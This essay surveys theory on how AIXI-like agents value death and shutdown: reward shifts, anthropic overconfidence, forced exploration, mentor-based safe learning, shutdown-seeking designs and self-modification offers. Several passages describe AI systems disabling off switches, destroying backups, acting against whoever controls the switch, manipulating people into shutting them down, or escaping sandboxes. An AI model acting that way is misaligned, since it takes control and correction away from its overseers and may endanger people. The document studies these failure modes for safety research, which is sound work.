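In the last row the designer has given death an explicit reward and moved it along with the others. Each value is then exactly 3 lower than in the first row, so the original order returns. This is why textbooks can treat the zero point of the reward scale as a matter of taste. When all probabilities add up to one and every outcome has its own reward, a shift changes the value of every policy equally. With missing probability, the shift applies only while the agent is alive. Subtracting a number *c* costs the safe policy *c* but the risky one only *c*/3, because the risky agent is not around for most of the discounted future. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number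 remains harmless, since zero stays where it is.)

The second row shows that the ranking of the two policies can change while every reward is still positive. Subtracting 1/2 produces a tie. Subtracting 3/4 leaves rewards of 0.25 and 1.25, which makes the safe policy worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42, so the agent will press the dangerous button at every step. Raising the rewards makes it cautious again. For example, adding 10 to the original rewards makes the safe policy worth 11 and the risky one 4.

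Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove two theorems about actions that lead to certain and immediate death. They assume that the agent knows its true environment and that at least one action has a value other than zero. The fatal action is worth 0. If no reward is ever negative, as when rewards lie between 0 and 1, some other action is worth more than 0, so the agent will not take the fatal one. If all rewards are negative, as when they lie between −1 and 0, everything except death is worth less than 0, so the agent will take a fatal action as soon as one is available. As the button example shows, an agent that refuses certain death may still accept a 50% risk of death at every step.

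What an agent expects after death can also matter when death is not permanent. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, mentions experiments by Burda and colleagues with game-playing agents whose only motive was curiosity. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen too often to find interesting.

### Why survivors become confident

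So far we have assumed the agent knows how dangerous its world is. An agent that has to learn this can use only its survival as evidence, because it can't learn from its own death.

Take any risky environment and construct a safe twin by rescaling the probabilities of the percepts at each step so that they add up to one. The two worlds agree about the relative probabilities of everything the agent might see, and differ only in that the twin never kills it. If the risk at some step is *L*, every percept is less probable in the risky world than in the twin by the factor 1 − *L*. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds by that factor each time the agent survives:

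$$\frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}}\;\longrightarrow\;(1-L)\,\frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}}$$

The odds on the risky world can only fall or stay the same. Suppose a robot starts with even odds between a safe world and one with a 10% risk of destruction at every step. After surviving 20 steps, its odds on the risky world are 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12 to 1, which is a probability of about 11%. Its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to 1.1%, but if it is in the risky world, the actual risk is still 10%.

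Near misses don't help the robot tell these two worlds apart, because anvils land beside it just as often in the safe twin as in the risky world. In the twin, however, they never hit it. This makes the twin a rather contrived hypothesis, and the universal prior may give it less weight. If the twin takes ten more bits to describe, the initial odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the risky world, and the robot has to survive 66 steps at a 10% risk per step before the twin looks more probable. A robot in the risky world can still be misled this way, but its chance of surviving that long is only about one in a thousand, close to the prior odds against the twin.

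A limit theorem also shows that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it follows, whatever the true risk. In a world with a constant 10% risk of death at each step, the probability of living for ever is zero, so the limit itself has little practical importance compared with AIXI's growing confidence, while it is still alive, that it will survive the next step.

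### Is the confidence a mistake?

Humanity may be in a similar position. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record makes us underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Nobody would be alive to find traces of a past eruption that killed everybody, so part of the space of possible histories is hidden from us. They call this part the anthropic shadow.

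In Ćirković and colleagues' main example, a huge eruption occurs in a given period with probability 50%, and humans survive such an eruption with probability 10%. Out of a thousand planets with these odds, 500 have no eruption, and humans survive the eruption on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, and the researchers conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that are certain to wipe us out.

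Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle accelerator experiments are safe. Hut and Rees reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any accelerator could reach, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record is not reassuring if the feared disaster is a collapse of the vacuum, because nobody could be alive to observe one.

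Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to find unusually quiet records but denies that they should raise their estimate of the risk to correct for this. Their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, because inhabitants are much more likely to last a long time on a planet with few of them.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose there are a million mild planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/11, and a million violent ones, where it is 1/2. Life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, about 391,000 mild planets still have life, compared with about 1,400 violent ones. A geologist on one of the surviving planets finds traces of exactly one eruption. About 39% of the surviving violent planets have such a record, but only 10% of the mild ones do. That difference alone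 favours the violent rate, which is 5.5 times the observed frequency. But the planets with such a record include only about 540 violent ones, compared with about 39,000 mild ones. The geologist should conclude, at odds of about 72 to 1, that the planet is mild and that the observed frequency is close to the true rate.

Thomas has a general argument for this. If the chance of surviving an eruption is *q*, the chance of surviving *k* eruptions is *q* to the power of *k*, whether eruptions are common or rare. Once the geologist has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal gives no further evidence about how often they occur. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin many times while his dog sometimes barks at heads. If the dog doesn't bark, the man should still estimate the coin's bias from the number of heads.

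The shadow argument gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, you can't infer from catching only large fish how many small fish are in the pond. However, the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with the fish, whereas our being here has a lot to do with how often catastrophes happen. Thomas points out that if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish.

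Thomas expects others to dispute one premise of his argument. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and some philosophers think that this changes how people should reason about them. Suppose you know only that you are somebody in a world of either 10 or 100 people. Learning that you are Jacob makes the smaller world ten times as probable relative to the larger one, because you had a better chance of being Jacob there. Thomas prefers to start from ordinary beliefs about chances and accept whatever they imply for such extreme ignorance. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record from a safe distance. She has essentially the same evidence as an Earthling and should draw the same conclusion, even though her existence never depended on the eruptions. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, also defends the naive estimate, but its writer admits to a high chance of having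 missed something because so many smart people accept the opposing argument.

Thomas's position is more convincing, at least for AIXI. AIXI fixes its prior before the first step, when it could still die at any later step. Thomas contrasts a researcher who seeks out 100-year-olds to learn whether their diet is healthy with one who picks young people at random and finds that they all live to 100. Only the second researcher has learned something about the diet, and AIXI is in the same position as that researcher. Its confidence is also accurate on average. If 100 robots start in the safe world and 100 in the risky one, about 112 are left after 20 steps, and 12 of those, or 11%, are in the risky world.

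That does not help the 12, who have each reasoned correctly and are 89% confident of being somewhere safe, but have a 10% chance of being destroyed at the next step. The calculation also depends on starting with even odds. An engineer who sends robots only into minefields should not give them that prior.

### "I will survive" and "I cannot die"

The agent's growing confidence concerns the actions it actually takes. Suppose the delivery robot's route runs along the top of a cliff. At each step, it can stay on the path, which is perfectly safe, or jump. It initially assigns equal probability to a world where jumping is fatal and one where jumping is harmless. All rewards are positive, and the path is good enough that the robot never jumps.

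After a thousand steps, the robot still considers the two worlds equally likely. The path is safe in both, so surviving on it is not evidence for either. The robot is certain that it will survive the next step because it intends to stay on the path, but it still believes that jumping would give it a 50% chance of dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter use a cliff of this kind to show that AIXI can become certain that it will survive without concluding that it is immortal.

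The robot that crosses the hostile crowd every day, by contrast, risks death each time, so each crossing it survives is evidence against the hypothesis that crossing is dangerous. The less an agent exposes itself to a danger, the longer it keeps its original fear of it. An observer may struggle to tell the cautious robot from the lucky one, since both are alive and expect to remain so. If each were offered a large reward for doing the dangerous thing, the robot on the cliff would still weigh the possible fall, while the one in the crowd would hardly hesitate.

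### Missing probability as ignorance

All this assumes that missing probability represents death. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program on AIXI's list may stop printing because it has run into an endless calculation, which might reflect the program more than the world. Conversely, a program can represent a fatal accident without stopping, by printing zero rewards forever.

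They propose that reading the missing probability as ignorance is just as natural. If a hypothesis gives 40% to one percept and 50% to another, the remaining 10% could belong to either or be divided between them. The hypothesis then represents a set of probability distributions, which theorists of imprecise probability call a credal set. This set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

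An agent needs a rule for choosing when it has a set of distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter examine a calculation called the Choquet integral, which for a bounded utility function *u* amounts to assuming the worst:

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

"Core" is the credal set, and the agent uses the lowest expected utility under any distribution in that set. If rewards cannot be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever. The death reading gives the same result, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal which reading is correct.

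The two readings give different results in the perilous environment, where the only rewards are 1 and 2. Under the death reading, always pressing button 2 was worth 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that it will get at least 1 at every step after the predictions stop, which adds another 2/3 and brings the value to 4/3. The risky button now beats the safe one, which is reasonable if pressing it threatens only the agent's ability to predict. But if the button really kills the agent, this calculation leads the agent to choose its own destruction.

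By contrast, the reversal does not occur under the ignorance reading. Subtracting 3 from both rewards also lowers the worst continuation by 3 per step, so the values become −2 for the safe button and −5/3 for the risky one, and their order stays the same. An agent of this kind with rewards between −1 and 0 has no reason to seek missing probability, because it assumes that missing probability leads to a reward of −1 at every step forever.

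The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. For suitable utility functions, an ordinary program can approximate the pessimistic value from below with a series of rising estimates. This is generally not possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so that none is missing, though an agent that did this could no longer use the missing probability as an estimate of its chance of dying. The death reading can also express more preferences. It allows a utility function to rank an early end above every possible continuation, as an agent whose goals outlast it might want. The ignorance reading cannot reproduce that ranking, because it values an early end at the worst of the possible continuations.

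### Agents that prefer to end

If shifting the rewards can make an agent seek its own destruction, engineers might use the shift as a safety device. The usual worry about powerful AI systems is that they will resist being switched off. In Stuart Russell's example, a machine that has to fetch coffee disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Martin, Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it is capable enough, instead of improving itself further.

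They present this as a new kind of tripwire, a mechanism that shuts a system down when it crosses some limit. Ordinary tripwires need a precise description of the limit, and a clever agent may find a way around it. A suicidal agent makes that description unnecessary because it seeks its own destruction. They also admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

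The theorems offer limited support for the device. They cover an agent that knows its environment and has a certain, immediate death available, but not one that is still looking for such a death. The effect also disappears if the agent's probabilities add up to one and its designers shift the reward for death along with the rest, or if the agent treats missing probability as ignorance and expects the worst. Engineers would have to give death its own reward, and its size would matter. In the perilous environment, the agent is indifferent between the buttons only when the shift is 1/2. It avoids risking its life on one side of that value and takes the risk on the other.

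A shutdown may also be temporary. An agent that expects more negative rewards after a restart has a reason to destroy its hardware and backups, and perhaps to act against the person with access to the switch.

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work from it, they would put barriers between the AI and its off button and remove them when it has completed its tasks. They claim three benefits. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than most of the things people want from an AI. An AI that can reach its off button will press it, whereas one that wants to make paperclips has reasons to gather resources and protect itself. And if the AI gets past the barriers without permission, it will switch itself off, which reveals that it has a dangerous ability.

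The best-known objection, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Frightening them might be the quickest way. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem, but their claim is most plausible when the AI can reach the shutdown button more easily than it can reach people.

Conitzer tries to arrange that. His AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that restrict what a program can do. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and between them is a fast, reliable off button. The AI's first goal is to shut itself down with the button, and its second, if it can't, is to be helpful. Any ability that would worry the designers should be enough to get the AI out of the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could tell the AI about a public website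 that triggers its shutdown as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI ever gains free access to the internet, or learns to persuade a person to visit a page, it can shut itself down immediately.

Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay while it rearranges the world to make its plan more reliable. If its goal is to press the button, it may find a way to do so without shutting down. If its goal is to be shut down, it may ignore the button and choose a more drastic method. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence about similar AIs might even pause before shutting down to help the others shut down, since that would be evidence that they are helping it. Conitzer thinks that wording the goal as shutting down "without outside help" might be enough to prevent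 this, but the example shows how carefully one would have to word the goal.

He also sketches a proof that the scheme works, mainly to show what assumptions it needs. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a lesser set that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox. The developers must test an AI whose abilities fall between these two sets before they build the dangerous one. That AI must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If these assumptions hold, no dangerous AI gets built, because an earlier one would have shut itself down and the developers would have stopped there. The first assumption requires the designers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second rules out sudden jumps in ability.

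The last assumption is about people, and it may be the hardest to secure. An AI that keeps switching itself off is of little use, so its owners will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until they have an AI that is dangerous and still can't reach the button. Conitzer also describes the opposite problem, in which the inner sandbox holds for years and people come to depend on the AI, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to leave. He therefore recommends locks that an AI can either open at once or never.

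## Learning in a world with fatal mistakes

Suppose a robot faces 500 unfamiliar levers. Most release some reward, but each new lever it pulls has a 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving the first 69 levers is about 50%, and its chance of surviving all 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%.

Trial and error works when an agent can make a mistake, notice it and do something else next time. A robot destroyed by pulling a lever can't learn from the mistake, so a working robot's records never contain a fatal lever. This also makes the robot overconfident, like the one that keeps crossing the hostile crowd. Even after pulling 68 harmless levers, it can't predict which of the others are fatal unless the levers resemble one another in some way.

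Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reduces the problem to a choice between two levers. In one world, lever A gives 1 point per step, while lever B leads to a state that gives 0 points forever. In the other world, the levers are swapped. An agent's regret is the gap between its reward and the reward of the best policy for the world it is in. Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per step shrinks to zero over time. No algorithm can achieve this in both of Kosoy's worlds, because the agent has to make its first choice before it has any evidence, and a wrong choice loses it a point at every step from then on.

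### Asymptotic optimality

A weaker standard ignores past losses and asks only that the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its present position. This is asymptotic optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use two versions of it. The strong version requires that, in every computable environment ν, with probability 1,

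$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\Big]=0$$

Here *V* is the expected discounted reward from now on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The starred value is for the best possible policy, and the other is for the agent's own policy π. The weak version requires only that the gap between them, averaged over time, tends to zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes for ever as long as they become rare.

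Both values start from the same history *h*, so a wrecked robot, like the robotic vehicle after its crash, meets the standard perfectly. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting the standard is dangerous.

Their theorem assumes that nothing the agent can do in the true environment brings its value close to 1, which would mean near-maximal reward for ever (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose access to it. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or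 an autopilot with no means of self-destruction left must have lost many ordinary abilities. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had such means.

The idea of the proof is to compare the true world with an imaginary one. Suppose lever 7 is fatal and the robot has always refused to pull it. Now imagine a world that is identical except that lever 7 leads to heaven, meaning maximal reward for ever. The two worlds have produced exactly the same history, because they differ only after a pull that the robot never makes. But in the imaginary world the robot is missing out on heaven at every step, so the gap in the formula never closes. That world is computable, so a robot that refuses lever 7 for ever isn't asymptotically optimal. (The proof needs the No Heaven Assumption because a robot that already had near-maximal reward would be missing almost nothing.)

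Heaven might also begin only on the second pull, or the thousandth. By the same reasoning, the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has a probability ε of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving *m* attempts is at most (1 − ε) to the power of *m*, which tends to zero as *m* grows.

The definition requires success in every computable world, including those the robot considers a billion to one against, so heaven counts even though the robot thinks it absurdly unlikely. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have jumped. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something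 wonderful all his life.

Weakly optimal agents fare slightly better in theory. Either they are destroyed, or destruction stops being regularly available, meaning available in a positive fraction of time steps. But Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not heaven is within reach. One of these, the Thompson sampling agent, repeatedly picks a world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were in that world. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from doing so.

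### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem applies only to asymptotically optimal agents. AIXI is not one, and it may stop exploring, as Cohen and colleagues show with a small example. Lever 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Lever 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step onward, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying lever 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that lever 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent sticks with lever 0.

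An agent that stops trying new actions may be wrong to do so and never find out, but that seems reasonable if it helps the agent survive. A robot that expects another 1,000 points of reward loses 10 points on average by accepting a 1% risk of destruction, so it should leave a new lever alone unless it expects to gain more than that by pulling it. But the robot could not have learned the 1% figure from its own fatal accidents. If its prior puts the risk at 0.001%, it will keep pulling new levers.

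The machine therefore has to get the knowledge from something other than experience. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can accomplish, somebody already has the necessary knowledge. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to give to the machine, so she proposes letting the machine ask for it instead.

### Handing the choice to an advisor

In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can delegate any decision to an advisor. The advisor then acts on the agent's behalf, and the agent sees the action and its result. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. The numbers of states and actions are also finite.

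The advisor must be ε-sane, Kosoy's term for an advisor that, in every state, avoids actions that destroy long-term value and takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. Such an advisor may still choose badly most of the time, provided the bad choices are recoverable. For example, if no lever is fatal, an advisor who pulls levers at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to the advisor could therefore do very poorly.

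The first condition lets the agent learn about danger without experiencing it. A sane advisor never pulls a fatal lever, so when the agent sees the advisor pull lever 3, it learns that lever 3 is safe in that state.

The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and finds a policy that would be optimal if the hypothesis were true. Before pulling the lever this policy selects, it checks whether the advisor might pull that lever under every hypothesis the agent still holds. If so, the agent pulls it. If not, the lever might be fatal, so the agent delegates to the advisor. It then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it pulls any lever it knows to be safe until the interval ends, or delegates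 if there is none.

An agent that discards unlikely hypotheses might discard the true one, but if it kept them all, a far-fetched hypothesis could keep it delegating for a very long time. Each delegation yields information about which hypothesis is true, at least on the order of ηε. The initial uncertainty among *N* hypotheses is ln *N*, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln *N* / (ηε).

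With suitable settings, and a discount factor γ close enough to 1, Kosoy's bound on regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)\;\le\;C\left(N^{6}\,\ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Regret here lies between 0 and 1. *C* is a constant, |𝒜| is the number of actions, and *t̄* reflects how harmful a recoverable mistake can be. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Making it sixteen times as long halves the bound on regret and roughly doubles the number of delegations. An agent with a long enough horizon therefore loses almost nothing and delegates only a tiny fraction of its decisions.

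The other factors are less encouraging. With 100 hypotheses, *N* to the sixth power is a trillion, so even ignoring the unknown constant *C*, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps. The agent also has to know its horizon in advance to choose its settings.

### If the advisor or the agent is corrupt

Kosoy's theorem covers neither a corrupt advisor nor a corrupt agent, but we can work out from its definitions where each would do damage. Suppose somebody bribes the advisor to pull lever 7, which destroys the robot one time in ten, and the robot survives. The robot then rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never pull lever 7, including all those in which the lever is dangerous. Bayesian updating can't raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, so the robot will pull lever 7 itself whenever it expects a higher reward from doing so.

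Adding the hypothesis that the advisor is corrupt would not make the theorem apply, because the theorem requires a sane advisor under every hypothesis on the list. It would also weaken the method, since seeing the advisor pull a lever would no longer prove the lever safe.

Action corruption in the agent breaks a different assumption, that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Suppose interference turns the robot's "left" into "right" but doesn't affect the advisor's actions. Even if the advisor repeatedly shows that going left is safe, the robot will drive off the right-hand side of the road when it tries to go left. Interference that affected both in the same way would do less harm, because the robot could learn it as a feature of the world. If the damage reaches the part of the robot that decides when to delegate, the robot may stop asking for help when it most needs it, and this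 scheme gives it no outside knowledge about itself.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar remedy without restricting the agent to a finite list of hypotheses. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments and leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its probability of handing over tends to zero. This probability tends to zero because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, and handing over at a fixed rate forever would require it to keep learning at a fixed rate.

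An approximation to Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps, whose locations it knew, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, all three of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was small and the mentor knew every trap, but it shows that Mentee can do well with a mentor that is cautious and otherwise rather aimless.

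Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploring. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, and if it has generalised badly from what it has seen, it can still walk into a trap. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by changing how the agent chooses. At each step, their pessimistic agent lists possible worlds in order of probability until the list covers more than a fraction β of its beliefs. Calling this list 𝓜 with superscript β, the agent follows the policy that does best in the worst world on the list:

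$$\pi^{\beta}:=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_{t}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

Suppose a familiar lever is worth 0.5 in every world. A new lever is worth 0.9 in a world with probability 70%, 0.8 in one with probability 20% and 0 in one with probability 8%. The new lever has an expected value of at least 0.79, so an ordinary Bayesian agent pulls it. So does a pessimistic agent with β at 0.85, because its list contains only the first two worlds. With β at 0.95, the list also includes the third world, so the agent stays with the familiar lever.

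An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. It samples a possible world and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs, then calculates the value of following that policy in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking. Their main safety result concerns any event *E* that has not yet happened:

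$$P\big[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The proof mirrors the argument about heaven, except that the imaginary world is now identical to the true world μ until *E* happens, after which it pays zero reward for ever. The two worlds make the same predictions until *E* happens, so evidence before then cannot change their relative probability, *c*<sub>*E*</sub>. If β is high enough, the bad world stays on the agent's list. Causing *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The pessimist therefore leaves alone the lever that the asymptotically optimal agent has to pull in case it leads to heaven.

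Designers don't have to tell the agent what *E* is, or even be able to describe it, as long as a program within the agent's computational limits could detect it from the history. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions, but it requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world starts with a weight *w* of one in a thousand and the bad world takes ten more bits to describe, making it about a thousand times less probable. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be about 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest beginning with a long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions. If that raised the weight of the true world to one half, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

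The agent can outperform its mentor despite its caution. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. But their performance guarantees hold only in the limit, with no indication of how long the agent takes to get there, and no computer could run the agent with a realistic range of hypotheses.

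### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give bounds for a finite number of rounds, using an agent that needs no prior over worlds. In each round *t*, the agent sees a situation *x* and either takes an action *y* or asks the mentor, who demonstrates one. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never sees this number, since in real life one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred. Its regret over *T* rounds is the mentor's chance of getting through all of them minus its own:

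$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)\;-\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Ordinary sublinear regret is too weak a guarantee here, because an agent can have a tiny average risk per round and still be almost certain to die eventually. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to tend to zero.

To decide when to ask its mentor, the agent needs to be able to apply what it learns in one situation to another. The assumption of local generalisation makes this possible by limiting the added risk. If the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a vanishing fraction of rounds can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided.

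The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe lever. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and two levers, and that *L* is 1. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe lever in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

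The situation improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. The agent of Plaut and colleagues keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It asks at random now and then, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor demonstrated the action it is about to take. The random questions keep its mistakes few, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake cheap. For two actions, they prove that the expected regret is at most

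$$C_1\,\frac{d\,L\,\log T}{\sigma\;T^{1/(2n+1)}}$$

and that the expected fraction of rounds in which the agent asks is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{T^{1/(4n+2)}}\left(D^{\,n}+\frac{d\,\log T}{\sigma}\right)$$

The two *C*s are constants, *d* measures how complex the policy class is, *n* is the number of features that describe a situation, and *D* is the greatest distance between any two situations. The number σ measures how far chance, rather than an adversary, spreads the situations out, and it matters for only one of the two kinds of policy class considered.

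The regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks a question both tend to zero, but the speed depends heavily on *n*. If we consider only the powers of *T*, the upper limit on that fraction over a million rounds is about 10% with one feature and about 72% with ten. With ten features, it does not fall to 10% until *T* reaches 10 to the power of 42. The agent may ask less often in practice, but ten features is a small number for a robot with a camera.

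An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could do so without doing anything useful. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could earn a high reward in a single attempt, in a world with irreversible actions, while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, published in a journal in 2026, shows that it can, by giving an algorithm whose regret and number of questions are both sublinear, even when there are infinitely many states.

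### Does this only move the problem to the advisor?

All these results assume an advisor who already avoids the fatal levers. One objection is that they only move the problem from the robot to the advisor. Someone still has to know which levers are fatal, and an advisor who learned this by trial and error would have been as unlikely to survive as the robot.

The knowledge does have to come from outside the agent, but an advisor needs much less of it than the objection suggests. Kosoy's advisor can perform poorly and need not be able to explain anything. It could be someone who has always walked round a mine shaft out of habit. A group can also acquire knowledge that no member could acquire alone, because people who see a lever kill somebody can warn the others. Cohen and colleagues compare their mentor to a parent who lets a child risk a broken arm, but prevents it from risking a broken neck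 until it can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because the sequence is too complicated to stumble upon, and may not recognise it when someone else begins it. Letting the mentor choose the action is therefore safer than letting the agent choose while the mentor watches for trouble.

More seriously, the advisor has to be safe in every situation where the agent might ask. Kosoy's definition of sanity requires this. But a capable agent may get into situations that no person has been in, where the advisor is guessing too. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their guarantee is trivial if the mentor will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, they suggest that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application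 altogether".

The agent can sometimes apply that advice to one decision at a time. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with two actions and no mentor, which tries to avoid irreparable errors by abstaining when the risk is too great. Abstaining works for a robot in front of a wall of levers, which can walk away, but not for a surgical robot halfway through an operation, since stopping may be as deadly as going on.

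## An agent offered a change to its own program

The robot in front of the levers was in danger because it did not know which ones were fatal. An agent can also give up its power to choose knowingly, if the reward is large enough. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) examine this possibility with an agent that closely resembles AIXI but can rewrite its own program. The environment can read the program but not alter it, so it can reward the agent for becoming a particular kind of program. In one such offer, which they call the Simpleton Gambit, the agent receives an extremely high reward if it turns itself into a program that takes the same action forever.

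### Who accepts the Simpleton Gambit

The LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility-maximising agent accepts an offer to become a simpleton in exchange for reward, because no other action yields as much reward. The agent valued its intelligence only as a means to reward, which the environment now supplies without it. If the agent has misunderstood the offer and receives no reward, it is trapped, because a simpleton can't do anything about it.

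Not every agent cares about reward, however. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, gives the utility functions of several kinds of agent, from which we can work out how each would respond. A reinforcement-learning agent counts its rewards, so it accepts. A goal-seeking agent gets credit once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to get there early, so it accepts if the offer brings those observations sooner than its own efforts would. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant step. It accepts if the environment promises to reveal enough, since even a simpleton can receive very informative observations.

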